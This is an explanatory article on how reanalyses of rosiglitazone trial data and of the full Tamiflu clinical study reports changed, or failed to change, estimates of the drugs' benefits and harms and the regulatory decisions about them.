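Nissen and Wolski repeated their 2007 meta-analysis in *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (2010) with 56 trials and 35,531 patients, this time including RECORD's final results. The odds ratio for heart attack fell from 1.43 to 1.28 (95% CI 1.02 to 1.63), and the odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.03 (95% CI 0.78 to 1.36).

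RECORD accounts for most of the change. Without it, the odds ratios were 1.39 for heart attack and 1.46 for cardiovascular death. Judging by the published confidence intervals, RECORD had about 40% of the statistical weight for heart attacks and over 60% for deaths. Anyone who distrusts RECORD has a reason to prefer the higher figures, but the interval for deaths without it still includes 1 (0.92 to 2.33).

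Nissen and Wolski also addressed the complaint that they had ignored trials without events. They grouped trials by the ratio of rosiglitazone patients to comparison patients and pooled the trials in each group, which let them include those with no events. Pooling in this way does not bias the comparison, because each trial contributes the same share of its group's rosiglitazone patients as of its comparison patients. The odds ratio for heart attack was again 1.28.

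### Participant data from 33 trials

In 2013 GSK launched a website through which outside researchers can request individual participant data from its trials. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, used it to request data from 59 rosiglitazone trials. A foundation, not GSK, paid for their work. They could use 34 trials, but left RECORD out of the main analysis because its data included a period of observational follow-up. The other 33 had 21,156 patients and a median length of 24 weeks. Eight tested the drug for conditions other than diabetes, such as psoriasis and Alzheimer's disease.

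| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (11,837 patients) | Comparison (9,319 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 274 | 219 | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) |
| Heart failure | 122 | 80 | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Heart attack | 147 | 133 | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Cardiovascular death | 15 | 10 | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
| Death from another cause | 22 | 13 | 1.18 (0.60 to 2.30) |

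The first row is a composite outcome, which Nissen and Wolski could not calculate from group totals. The four separate counts for rosiglitazone add up to 306, so counting each patient once makes a real difference. Heart failure probably explains much of the 33% increase, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge. Heart failure is the only one of the four outcomes whose confidence interval excludes 1.

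They then added trials for which they had only summaries. For heart attack, this added 103 trials with 23,683 patients, and the odds ratio fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). For cardiovascular death, it was 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74). It isn't obvious which heart attack figure to prefer. The added trials were mostly small, with unclear or poor methods, and some may have enrolled healthier patients after safety concerns were raised in 2007. But the results of the 33 trials were lopsided, which can mean that trials with unfavourable or favourable results are missing, and the lopsidedness disappeared when the other trials were included.

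Wallach and colleagues repeated the calculation with many methods, and the estimates for heart attack ranged from 1.07 to 1.30. Part of the spread arises because methods that cannot handle a zero often add 0.5 to every cell of a trial's table. Suppose nobody has a heart attack in a trial with 200 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. The odds ratio becomes (0.5 ÷ 200.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100.5), or 0.50, as if the drug halved the risk. Such a trial gets little weight, but many rosiglitazone trials had more patients on the drug, so these small errors lower the combined estimate. A correction scaled to the size of each group gives an odds ratio of 1 in this example, and switching to it consistently raised the estimates. In one analysis of the 33 trials, the odds ratio for cardiovascular death went from 0.97 to 1.15.

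The objection to the 2007 paper about uneven dropout rates remains unanswered. Participant data can include the dates needed to correct for this, but Wallach and colleagues did not analyse timing, partly because they could not have combined the results with those from trials that had only summary data. This omission matters because they rated 30 of the 34 trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias from incomplete data.

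### Why the counts changed more than the odds ratios

Wallach and colleagues could compare participant data with GSK's summaries for 29 trials that earlier meta-analyses had included. The participant data showed more heart attacks in 26 of the trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. Their breakdown for heart attacks adds up to 30 trials, so one of the figures must be off by one. They conclude that participant data may be necessary to classify adverse events accurately.

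RECORD suggests that at least some of the gap has a less dramatic explanation than the company hiding heart attacks in its summaries of 26 trials.

| Who counted RECORD's events | Heart attacks, rosiglitazone | Heart attacks, comparison | Cardiovascular deaths, rosiglitazone | Cardiovascular deaths, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original committee | 64 | 56 | 60 | 71 |
| Duke's physicians | 68 | 60 | 88 | 96 |
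| Wallach and colleagues | 167 | 158 | 44 | 42 |

Wallach and colleagues counted any event whose dictionary term matched their list, whereas the two committees read medical records and applied a definition. The longer follow-up may also have added events. Duke's physicians had examined 1,474 suspected heart attacks and accepted 137, in 128 patients, so they are unlikely to have overlooked another 200. A cardiologist might also have rejected many of the extra events in the smaller trials. The company had already coded the datasets, and Wallach and colleagues could not check the terms against case report forms.

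The number of heart attacks in RECORD more than doubles depending on who counts them, but the ratio between the groups stays between about 1.06 and 1.14. Likewise, where Wallach and colleagues had both sources for the other trials, the odds ratios were broadly the same whichever source they used.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack, compared with 14 of 1,000 on placebo, but the summaries record only half of the events in each group, so the analyst sees 10 and 7. The odds ratio hardly changes, but the risk difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points and the number needed to harm doubles from 167 to 333. The confidence interval for the odds ratio also widens by about 40%, which makes a real harm easier to miss. Summaries can therefore be good enough for detecting a relative risk but poor for telling a patient how large the danger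 is.

This works only if events are lost at the same rate in both groups. That assumption is reasonable when nobody who records or codes an event knows which treatment the patient received, but it is poor in an open-label trial. The assumption also fails if a drug causes a kind of event that the coding tends to obscure.

### What held up

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
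| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |
| RECORD, 2009 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36) |
| RECORD, Duke recount, 2013 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
| Wallach and colleagues, participant data | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
| Wallach and colleagues, with summaries added | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |

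The finding of extra heart attacks held up in that all six estimates in the table are above 1. They are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the analyses share many trials. RECORD is the main new evidence, and on its own it is compatible with no effect. An increase in heart attacks is still more likely than not, but nobody has established it beyond reasonable doubt.

Later estimates suggest that rosiglitazone increases heart attack risk by roughly 10% to 30%, less than the 2007 paper reported. Some of this drop was predictable from the 2007 data, which included so few heart attacks that an odds ratio had to reach about 1.39 to be statistically significant. If the true odds ratio was 1.2, any estimate large enough to be significant would have been too high.

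The claim about deaths had the weakest support in 2007, and later data have supported it least. A meta-analysis of four longer trials that year, described in *Thiazolidinediones*, found a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attack but 0.90 for cardiovascular death. None of the later data shows a clear increase in deaths, although the confidence intervals are too wide to exclude one.

The best-established harm is heart failure, which was not the subject of the 2007 paper. The FDA had already warned of it in 2001 and 2006.

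### What the regulators decided

| Decision | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| 2007: the FDA issues an alert, then a boxed warning about reduced blood flow to the heart; Europe adds warnings for patients with heart disease | Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis, GSK's own pooled analyses, inconclusive interim results from RECORD |
| 2008: the FDA asks for cardiovascular evidence on new diabetes drugs | The same, and the lack of large heart trials |
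| 2010: Europe suspends rosiglitazone; the FDA restricts it | RECORD's final results and Marciniak's criticism of them, the updated meta-analysis, a study of Medicare patients |
| 2013: the FDA lifts its restrictions on distribution | Duke's recount |

The 2007 warnings about rosiglitazone were proportionate to the evidence. The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that July that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, and doctors could still prescribe it with a warning in place.

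The 2010 decisions are harder to compare, because US and European regulators reached different conclusions from much the same data. Of the FDA's 33 advisers, twelve voted to withdraw the drug, ten to control prescriptions much more tightly, seven to strengthen the warnings and three to change nothing, while one abstained. The FDA kept the drug on sale, but only through specialised mail-order pharmacies.

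European regulators had the better argument, because a closely related drug, pioglitazone, was available. In the Medicare study, which covered 227,571 people over 65, those on rosiglitazone had 25% more heart failure and 14% more deaths than those on pioglitazone, but only 6% more heart attacks, a difference that chance could explain. The study was observational, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. But patients gave up little by switching to pioglitazone, so regulators did not need proof of harm to prefer it.

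By 2013 the estimated heart attack risk had barely changed, but the FDA was more confident that RECORD's events had been handled honestly. The advisers were reassured about the trial but still uncertain about the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*. Sixteen of the 33 advisers from 2010 were absent, and by Journal Watch's rough count most of those absent had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. The FDA replaced the pharmacy restrictions with training for prescribers, while rosiglitazone remained suspended in Europe.

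The FDA's 2008 guidance has had wider effects than any of these decisions. In it, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show before approval that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of major cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company might have to run another trial after approval. Wallach and colleagues note that most of their upper limits for rosiglitazone exceed 1.3, but they did not calculate the combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke that such trials usually use. In RECORD, the upper limit for that combination was 1.15, so rosiglitazone would have passed, partly because 17 fewer strokes offset its eight extra heart attacks.

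Companies ran large heart trials to meet the requirement, and in 2015 one trial unexpectedly showed that SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, reduced heart failure, according to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*. FDA advisers debated in 2018 whether the requirement was still worthwhile. In March 2020 the agency proposed new guidance without the fixed limits. It instead asked companies to include more older patients and more people with heart or kidney disease in pre-approval trials.

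## What did the full Tamiflu trial reports show that the published papers did not?

Nissen and Wolski could start from results GSK had already posted, but Roche's online summaries of its Tamiflu trials were too short to settle outsiders' doubts about the drug. A group of reviewers therefore spent about four years asking for the clinical study reports.

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that new influenza viruses need to escape from an infected cell. Roche designed its main treatment trials to test whether the drug shortened the illness, but governments stockpiled it largely because they believed it prevented pneumonia and kept people out of hospital.

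### The paper behind the stockpiles

According to Doshi and colleagues, most and perhaps all of the official claims about complications go back to one paper. *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (2003), by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, pooled ten placebo-controlled trials with 3,564 participants. Roche had run the trials and supported the analysis. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in a journal.

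The main results cover the 2,413 participants with laboratory-confirmed influenza. A lower respiratory complication, such as bronchitis or pneumonia, led to antibiotics in 10.3% of those on placebo and 4.6% of those on Tamiflu, a reduction of 55%. Eighteen of the 1,063 placebo patients and nine of the 1,350 Tamiflu patients went to hospital for any reason, which the paper gives as a 59% reduction.

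The hospital figure is based on only 27 people who were admitted. If three more of the treated patients had gone to hospital, the P value would have risen above 0.05. The figure also leaves out participants who did not have influenza, among whom admissions were slightly more common on Tamiflu (1.9%) than on placebo (1.7%). The abstract does not say how many of these uninfected participants took Tamiflu and how many took placebo. If the proportions were the same as among the infected participants, including them lowers the reduction from 59% to about 37%, with a P value of about 0.1.

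The result for respiratory complications is more robust, since the same rough calculation still gives a 47% reduction. But readers of the paper could not tell how investigators had decided who had a complication.

Cochrane, an international network of researchers, produces systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials on a question. Its 2006 review of influenza drugs took the finding on complications from Kaiser's paper. The US Department of Health and Human Services predicted that Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions and save lives, and the vaccine advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote that it would make complications less likely. By the time of the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on stockpiling the drug. The World Health Organization planned to stop a new pandemic at its source by giving the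 drug to everyone in the area, which assumed it would stop people from infecting each other. The FDA had never approved it for that purpose.

### Four years of requests

Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, raised the first doubts about the 2006 Cochrane review in 2009, when he submitted a comment pointing out that its conclusion about complications depended on a pooled analysis of mostly unpublished trials. The Cochrane reviewers had not seen those trials, and they asked Roche for the data.

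On 8 October 2009 Roche declined, saying that another group of independent experts was already doing a similar analysis. It also offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data, and the existence of the agreement, secret. They refused to sign because readers of a systematic review need to know where its numbers come from. In December they published their concerns in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and Roche promised in reply to release "full study reports" on the ten trials "within the coming days".

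Roche then sent about 3,200 pages, roughly a quarter of what it had promised, since ten Tamiflu reports of average length would have come to about 13,000. The reviewers did not notice the shortfall at first, and Roche later complained that they had seemed satisfied in March 2010. The missing parts included the trial protocols and the full history of their amendments, which are needed to check whether an outcome was prespecified.

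Roche's reasons for withholding the rest kept changing. In a letter in August 2010, it questioned the reviewers' independence, noting that some of them had already criticised Tamiflu in print and that they copied journalists into their emails. Roche had some grounds for worrying that hostile analysts would pick out unfavourable numbers, but a published analysis plan guards against this better than secrecy does, and Roche had asked for one in the same letter. The reviewers published their plan and sent it to Roche in December. In January 2011 Roche replied that the reviewers already had all the trial data they needed.

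The EMA was more forthcoming, answering a freedom of information request in 2011 with more than 20,000 pages, though these were also only parts of the study reports. It had redacted very little, and the reviewers found nothing commercially sensitive. This weakens Roche's argument that intellectual property prevented disclosure.

Roche finally supplied full reports in 2013, and GSK did the same for zanamivir (Relenza), its inhaled drug of the same class. With the EMA's documents, the reviewers had 107 clinical study reports. They put the whole set online with their review on 9 April 2014, according to a timeline by CEBM, an Oxford research centre whose director was one of the reviewers. Anyone who disagreed with them could work from the same documents.

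### Reading reports instead of papers

The final review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), used data from the study reports instead of the journal papers. Partial reports had already given the reviewers reasons to distrust the papers. Serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose papers mentioned none, and some trials were published ten years after they ended. The people listed as responsible for a trial could also differ between the report and the paper. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* says that medical writers in contact with Roche's marketing department drafted some of the papers, although at least one named author denied that his paper was ghost-written. A ghost-written paper can still have accurate numbers, but its named authors are in a poor position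 to vouch for them.

The reviewers first checked whether each trial had a suitable design and whether its report was complete, internally consistent, and consistent with other documents about the same trial. Trials that passed went into the formal analysis. Of the 83 Tamiflu trials they had reports on, 23 passed, and the results came from 20 of these, with 9,623 participants.

The number of trials dropped from 83 to 23 partly because the review covered only placebo-controlled trials in people who had caught influenza naturally or might have been exposed to it. Many of the other Tamiflu trials were pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how the body absorbs and clears a drug. In others, researchers deliberately infected healthy volunteers. Those trials could not have answered the reviewers' questions even if Roche had reported them fully.

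The 20 remaining trials also had flaws. Half of the reports did not adequately show that investigators could not predict which treatment the next patient would get. In 11 trials the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some patients or doctors may have guessed who was taking the drug. A correct guess could easily affect how patients recorded their symptoms or whether a doctor diagnosed a cough as bronchitis, but it would have less effect on whether someone went to hospital.

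The placebos may also have contained active substances. If one of these upset the stomach, Tamiflu's stomach side effects would look smaller by comparison. A doctor reading a journal paper would normally assume that the placebo was inert, and would have no way to check.

### A complication or a side effect?

The study reports also revealed a problem with how investigators had classified illnesses. If a patient develops bronchitis during a trial, the investigator can record it as a complication of influenza, which counts in the assessment of the drug's benefits, or as an adverse event, which goes into the safety tables. The same illness can therefore appear under benefits in one document and under harms in another.

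Two public documents already contained signs of this. EMA's *Scientific Discussion* (2005) describes the assessment behind the European approval, and Roche's US label (October 2001) lists common adverse events.

| Source | Adults and adolescents counted | Illness | Placebo | Tamiflu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | Confirmed influenza | Lower respiratory complication treated with antibiotics | 10.3% | 4.6% |
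| EMA | Confirmed influenza | Any secondary illness treated with antibiotics | 13% | 9% |
| EMA | All patients | Any secondary illness treated with antibiotics | 12% | 9% |
| EMA | All patients, standard dose | Bronchitis as an adverse event | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Roche, US label | All patients, standard dose | Bronchitis as an adverse event | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| EMA | All patients, standard dose | Pneumonia as an adverse event | 0.8% | 0.9% |

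The rows draw on overlapping but different sets of trials, so they need not agree exactly. Still, bronchitis accounts for most of the benefit in the EMA's analysis of complications, while the US label lists it among the events more common on Tamiflu than on placebo. Investigators recorded pneumonia as an adverse event equally often in both groups.

The EMA's table also has a column for patients who took double the standard dose. None of these 447 people had bronchitis recorded as an adverse event, compared with 39 of the 1,057 on the standard dose. The same rate would have produced about 16 cases. It's more likely that investigators in the trials that tested the double dose recorded bronchitis somewhere else, or that the table contains an error, than that the double dose prevented every case.

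The reviewers could not correct this by reclassifying the cases, because no trial had defined pneumonia or any other complication. Roche's treatment trials also reported no results for pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Even with complete records, no reanalysis could supply that confirmation for patients who had not been X-rayed.

### Who had influenza?

Jefferson and colleagues analysed the whole intention-to-treat population, whether or not the patients had influenza. Kaiser and colleagues had concentrated on confirmed influenza, which seems sensible for testing an influenza drug.

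The average effect in everyone treated is closer to what a doctor can expect than the effect in only those patients who had influenza, because a doctor who prescribes Tamiflu within two days of the first symptoms usually has no test result. About 70% of patients in the treatment trials turned out to have influenza, and the EMA expected a lower share in ordinary practice, where doctors have less information about when an epidemic has begun.

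The study reports also showed that, in the treatment trials, adults on Tamiflu were less likely than adults on placebo to have a fourfold rise in antibodies against the virus, a standard sign of influenza infection. The risk ratio (the risk on Tamiflu divided by the risk on placebo) was 0.92 (95% CI 0.86 to 0.97), and the absolute difference was five percentage points. If the drug itself lowers the antibody response, it affects who counts as infected, and random assignment no longer ensures that the infected patients in the two groups are comparable.

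A hypothetical trial of a useless drug shows how much this could matter. Each group has 1,000 people, of whom 30 go to hospital. In the placebo group, tests classify 650 people as infected, and 20 of them (3.1%) go to hospital. In the drug group, 650 people would also have been classified as infected without the drug, but 50 of them do not show the antibody rise, so only 600 are counted.

- If two of those 50 people go to hospital, the rate among the remaining 600 is 18 in 600, or 3.0%, and the comparison is almost unaffected.
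- If the 50 are frail people with weak immune responses and ten of them go to hospital, the rate is 10 in 600, or 1.7%. The useless drug now appears to prevent nearly half of all admissions.

The second case is far-fetched. It would also make admissions among people classified as uninfected much more common on the drug (5.0%) than on placebo (2.9%). In Kaiser's data those two rates were nearly equal. The antibody effect is a good reason to report results for everyone, but it probably explains little of the reduction in admissions that Kaiser and colleagues found.

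### What the 2014 review found

| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu | 95% confidence interval | Number needed to treat or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 8.4 to 25.1 hours | |
| Hospital admission | No significant effect (difference of 0.15 points) | −0.78 to 0.91 points | |
| Complications that were serious or led to withdrawal | No significant effect (difference of 0.07 points) | −0.78 to 0.44 points | |
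| Unverified pneumonia | 1.00 point fewer | 0.22 to 1.49 points | 100 to benefit |
| Nausea | 3.66 points more | 0.90 to 7.39 points | 28 to harm |
| Vomiting | 4.56 points more | 2.39 to 7.58 points | 22 to harm |
| Diarrhoea | 2.33 points fewer | 0.14 to 3.81 points | 43 to benefit |
| Cardiac events | 0.68 points fewer | 0.04 to 1.0 points | 148 to benefit |

All of these results are for adults taking Tamiflu as a treatment, and "points" are percentage points.

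The full reports did not contradict the published trials on symptoms. Patients scored seven symptoms, such as cough and headache, twice a day, and were counted as recovered once all seven had been mild or absent for about a day. In the two main trials in healthy adults, the median recovery time among those with confirmed influenza was 29 and 32 hours shorter on Tamiflu. If the drug saves 30 hours for the 70% of patients who are infected and none for the rest, the average saving is 21 hours, which is within the review's interval. Weaker results in elderly and chronically ill patients would lower the average further. The review estimated that patients on Tamiflu recover in 6.3 days instead of seven.

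Healthy children gained more, at 29 hours (12 to 47), while the review found no effect in children with asthma.

The finding on hospital admissions does not prove that Tamiflu fails to prevent them, though it is often cited as proof. Only about 1.7% of infected placebo patients in Kaiser's ten trials went to hospital. If the drug prevented a third of such admissions, the rate would fall by less than 0.6 percentage points, well within the review's confidence interval. The review did remove the evidence that Tamiflu cuts admissions by more than half. A later meta-analysis of 15 trials, covered by NEJM Journal Watch, also did not find significantly fewer admissions.

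Pneumonia is the one complication for which the review found a significant benefit in adults. The risk ratio was 0.55, meaning that the risk of pneumonia on Tamiflu was 55% of the risk on placebo. Converting this into a number needed to treat also requires the risk on placebo, which the other published figures imply was about 2.2%:

- Risk on Tamiflu: 2.22% × 0.55 = 1.22%
- Risk difference: 2.22% − 1.22% = 1.00 percentage point
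- Number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.0100 = 100

The same calculation converts the ends of the confidence interval, risk differences of 1.49 and 0.22 percentage points, to risk ratios of about 0.33 and 0.90. These correspond to treating 67 and about 450 people, respectively, to prevent one case.

The number needed to treat depends on the patients' risk of pneumonia. If the risk ratio also held for people with a 10% chance of pneumonia, treating 22 of them would prevent one case. Roche's trials in patients with chronic heart or lung disease provided little evidence that it does.

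The larger doubt is whether these cases were pneumonia. The reviewers called the outcome "self reported, investigator-mediated, unverified". A patient described an illness and an investigator recorded it, without having to confirm it. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Those trials contain fewer cases than the full set, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. Alternatively, Tamiflu may make people feel better sooner and therefore less likely to report a bad cough as pneumonia. The reports do not contain enough information to choose between these explanations. The review found no significant effect of Tamiflu on bronchitis, which accounted for most of the benefit in the EMA's analysis.

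Jefferson and colleagues went further and concluded that the evidence did not fit the idea that the drugs act specifically on the influenza virus. This is one of their weaker conclusions. It relies partly on the finding that zanamivir seemed to shorten symptoms about equally in infected and uninfected adults, but comparisons between subgroups often miss real differences. For Tamiflu, a Roche-funded analysis found a benefit only in patients with confirmed influenza, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*.

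### The harms

The findings on nausea and vomiting are solid. Both side effects had been on the label for years, and both are common enough for the trials to measure well. The review's estimates imply that giving Tamiflu to 1,000 adults with influenza-like illness would lead to about ten fewer reports of pneumonia, 37 more people with nausea and 46 more who vomit. In children, the drug caused one extra case of vomiting for every 19 treated.

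The psychiatric findings are new but less certain. In the trials that tested Tamiflu for prevention, psychiatric adverse events were 1.06 percentage points more common on the drug, or one extra case for every 94 people. The confidence interval, from 0.07 to 2.76 points, barely excludes zero. These trials are the best ones for detecting psychiatric effects of the drug because most participants did not have influenza, which can itself cause confusion and abnormal behaviour. The result combines the weeks during and after treatment.

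The two main treatment trials in healthy adults provide some evidence of a psychiatric effect, because psychiatric events became more frequent as the dose rose from placebo to the standard dose to double the standard dose (P = 0.038). The EMA had seen "no obvious pattern" of effects on the central nervous system when it assessed the drug.

But the reviewers tested many outcomes, and some will reach significance by chance. The interval for the reduction in cardiac events comes just as close to zero, and few people would prescribe Tamiflu to protect the heart. The review's conclusions mention the psychiatric events but not the cardiac ones. They also list kidney problems among the harms of Tamiflu, although the interval for that estimate includes the possibility of no effect. Treating all three as leads for further study would have been more consistent.

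Tamiflu helped prevent symptomatic influenza, as its label stated. In trials of individuals, it reduced symptomatic cases by 3.05 percentage points, so 33 people had to take it for one to benefit. In households, where someone had often just fallen ill, the number was seven. The review found no significant effect on infections without symptoms, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the drug had an effect (risk ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.39 to 3.33). This is a serious gap in the evidence for the World Health Organization's plan, since people without symptoms may still pass on the virus.

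### What the regulators already knew

The FDA had the full study reports from the start and was never enthusiastic about Tamiflu. When the agency approved the drug in 1999, the published claim was that it shortened influenza by about 1.3 days. The director of the FDA's antiviral division called this benefit "modest" and its clinical relevance "a highly subjective question", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter. In April 2000 the FDA cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming that the drug reduced complications.

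According to the 2001 label, serious bacterial infections can accompany or follow influenza, and "TAMIFLU has not been shown to prevent such complications." A doctor who read the label was better informed on this point than one who relied on the 2006 Cochrane review.

The label and Kaiser's paper can both be correct, because the label refers to serious bacterial infections, while most of the complications in the pooled trials were probably bronchitis. A drug could prevent many cases of bronchitis without preventing any serious infections. The two sources conflict more clearly on people with chronic heart or lung disease, who are most at risk from influenza. The label reports no difference in complications between Tamiflu and placebo in these patients. Kaiser and colleagues reported a 34% reduction in people "at increased risk", but Roche's trials in at-risk adults also included healthy people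 over 65. In the EMA's figures, secondary illnesses needing antibiotics fell from 19% to 12% among the elderly, but only from 20% to 18% among the chronically ill. Combining the two groups made Tamiflu look useful for chronically ill patients, although nobody had shown that it worked for them.

The FDA put its view on the label but did little else with it. Doshi and colleagues point out that it never publicly challenged the Department of Health and Human Services or the CDC, both parts of the same government, when they made much larger claims for the drug.

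The EMA reached a more favourable position with less information. It did not have all the full study reports when the European Union authorised Tamiflu on 20 June 2002. Its official product summary stated that the drug significantly reduced complications, with a P value of 0.001. This appears to be the result its assessors had accepted for confirmed influenza, a fall from 13% to 9% in secondary illnesses treated with antibiotics (P = 0.0012).

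Even without the full reports, the EMA had enough information to make a weaker claim about complications. The assessors' document was almost as cautious as the US label. They wrote that the whole reduction in complications among adults came from acute bronchitis, that no single trial had shown a significant difference, and that Roche had not demonstrated a benefit in patients with chronic heart or lung disease. They expected that drugs of this class "will not play a major role during typical influenza seasons", though they might in a pandemic. The product summary's line about complications left out most of these reservations. The full reports would have let the EMA see that the trials had no definition of pneumonia.

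The 2014 review did not change official advice at once. On the day it appeared, the CDC repeated its recommendation to treat influenza with Tamiflu or zanamivir. That October, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should fund, judged that the review was unlikely to alter its guidance. Genentech, Roche's US subsidiary, now tells American patients more bluntly than the 2001 label did that Tamiflu "does not prevent bacterial infections that may happen with the flu".

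## Why do analysts with full access to the Tamiflu data still disagree?

Less than a year after the Cochrane review, a second group analysed Roche's trials and concluded that Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions among people with influenza. In *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), Dobson, Whitley and colleagues combined individual participant data from nine trials with 4,328 patients. Roche supplied the data through a secure website. According to CEBM (2015), Roche also paid for the work through a grant to a foundation, though the paper states that neither had any role in the analysis.

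Neither group had quite all the data. Dobson and colleagues had data on each individual patient, but their listed sources did not include the clinical study reports, as three of the Cochrane reviewers complained in a letter excerpted by CEBM (2015). The Cochrane reviewers had those reports, with protocols and narratives of serious events, but worked mostly from group totals.

### Where the two analyses agree

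| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Jefferson and colleagues, everyone treated | Dobson and colleagues, everyone treated | Dobson and colleagues, confirmed influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Nausea | 3.66 points more | 3.7 points more | |
| Vomiting | 4.56 points more | 4.7 points more | |
| Hospital admission | 0.15 points fewer (0.91 fewer to 0.78 more) | | 1.1 points fewer (0.3 to 1.4 fewer) |
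| Chest complication treated with antibiotics | | | 3.8 points fewer (2.2 to 5.0 fewer) |

When the two groups measured the same thing in the same kind of patients, they got almost the same result. Even the gap between 18 and 25 hours is about what one would expect if the third of patients without influenza gained nothing.

This agreement limits how much of the dispute Roche's money can explain. Carl Heneghan, one of the Cochrane reviewers, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new meta-analysis investigating effectiveness and side-effects of Tamiflu* that seven of eight assessments by researchers with financial conflicts had favoured this class of drugs, compared with five of 29 by researchers without them. But any influence from the sponsor would have to be in the choice of outcomes, since it does not appear in the calculations. Tom Jefferson was therefore right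 to ask when Dobson and colleagues had written their protocol and whether they had published it. The critics had commitments too. Rokuro Hama, another Cochrane reviewer, had written two books on the harms of Tamiflu and other drugs and given expert opinions in 14 cases of adverse reactions, according to the declaration in *Oseltamivir for influenza*, by Jones, Hama and Del Mar.

The results on hospital admission also conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A reduction of between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points would fit both confidence intervals. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that Dobson and colleagues had only 31 admissions: nine among 1,591 infected patients on Tamiflu and 22 among 1,302 on placebo. Kaiser's 2003 paper had nearly as many, with 27.

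### Everyone treated, or only the infected?

Patients joined Roche's trials before anyone knew whether they had influenza. Roche later classed them as infected if the virus grew from a swab taken before the first dose, or if their antibodies rose at least fourfold in the following weeks. The treatment can affect only the antibody result.

Supporters of analysing only infected patients argue that Tamiflu acts on an influenza enzyme and cannot be expected to help someone with a different virus. Dobson and colleagues found that the drug shortened symptoms in infected patients but found no benefit in the others. A response to the BMJ's news article *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir* called results for everyone treated "misleading and biased toward not finding benefit".

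The Cochrane reviewers object that the weaker antibody response on Tamiflu makes this comparison unreliable. *Appendix 8 Post-protocol hypotheses* (Heneghan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the odds of being classed as infected were 17% lower on Tamiflu than on placebo (odds ratio 0.83, 95% CI 0.73 to 0.94). The reviewers found no such difference for zanamivir. Roche has repeatedly maintained that Tamiflu does not affect antibody production, and the FDA has taken the same view.

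An invented trial shows how each approach can go wrong. Each treatment is given to 1,500 people, of whom 1,000 really have influenza. One drug prevents 12 of the 20 hospital admissions that influenza would otherwise cause. The other prevents none but suppresses the antibody rise in 60 infected people, including 12 who go to hospital.

| Hospital admissions | Placebo | Drug that works | Useless drug that hides infections |
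|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as infected | 20 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 | 8 of 940 |
| Classed as uninfected | 10 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 22 of 560 |
| Everyone | 30 of 1,500 | 18 of 1,500 | 30 of 1,500 |

An analyst who looks only at the first row will conclude that both drugs cut admissions by more than half, and both results are statistically significant. One who looks only at the last row will correctly dismiss the useless drug but will also find no significant effect of the good one (risk ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.34 to 1.07), because admissions it could not have prevented dilute the comparison. Publishing all three rows would have made the useless drug easy to spot.

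In Roche's trials, the hidden infections are probably too few to matter much. An odds ratio of 0.83 means that about 64% of Tamiflu patients were classed as infected instead of 68%, so roughly 100 infected people may be missing from the Tamiflu side of Dobson's analysis. If they went to hospital as often as infected patients on placebo, about two admissions are missing. The result would become non-significant only if four or five were missing. That many could be missing if the patients left out were unusually frail, but nobody has shown that they were.

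The reviewers' best evidence of a larger bias is that Tamiflu appeared to shorten symptoms more among infected patients in trials where treated patients were less likely to be classed as infected (correlation −0.83, P = 0.01). They found no clear correlation when they looked at everyone treated. But they used only a handful of trials and left out one in chronically ill adults because the drug had shown no effect there. The correlation could also arise without bias. An effective antiviral might leave the immune system with less virus to react to, so the antibody response would be weakest in the trials where the drug worked best. If so, it would be harder to maintain Jefferson and colleagues' claim that the drug has no specific effect on influenza.

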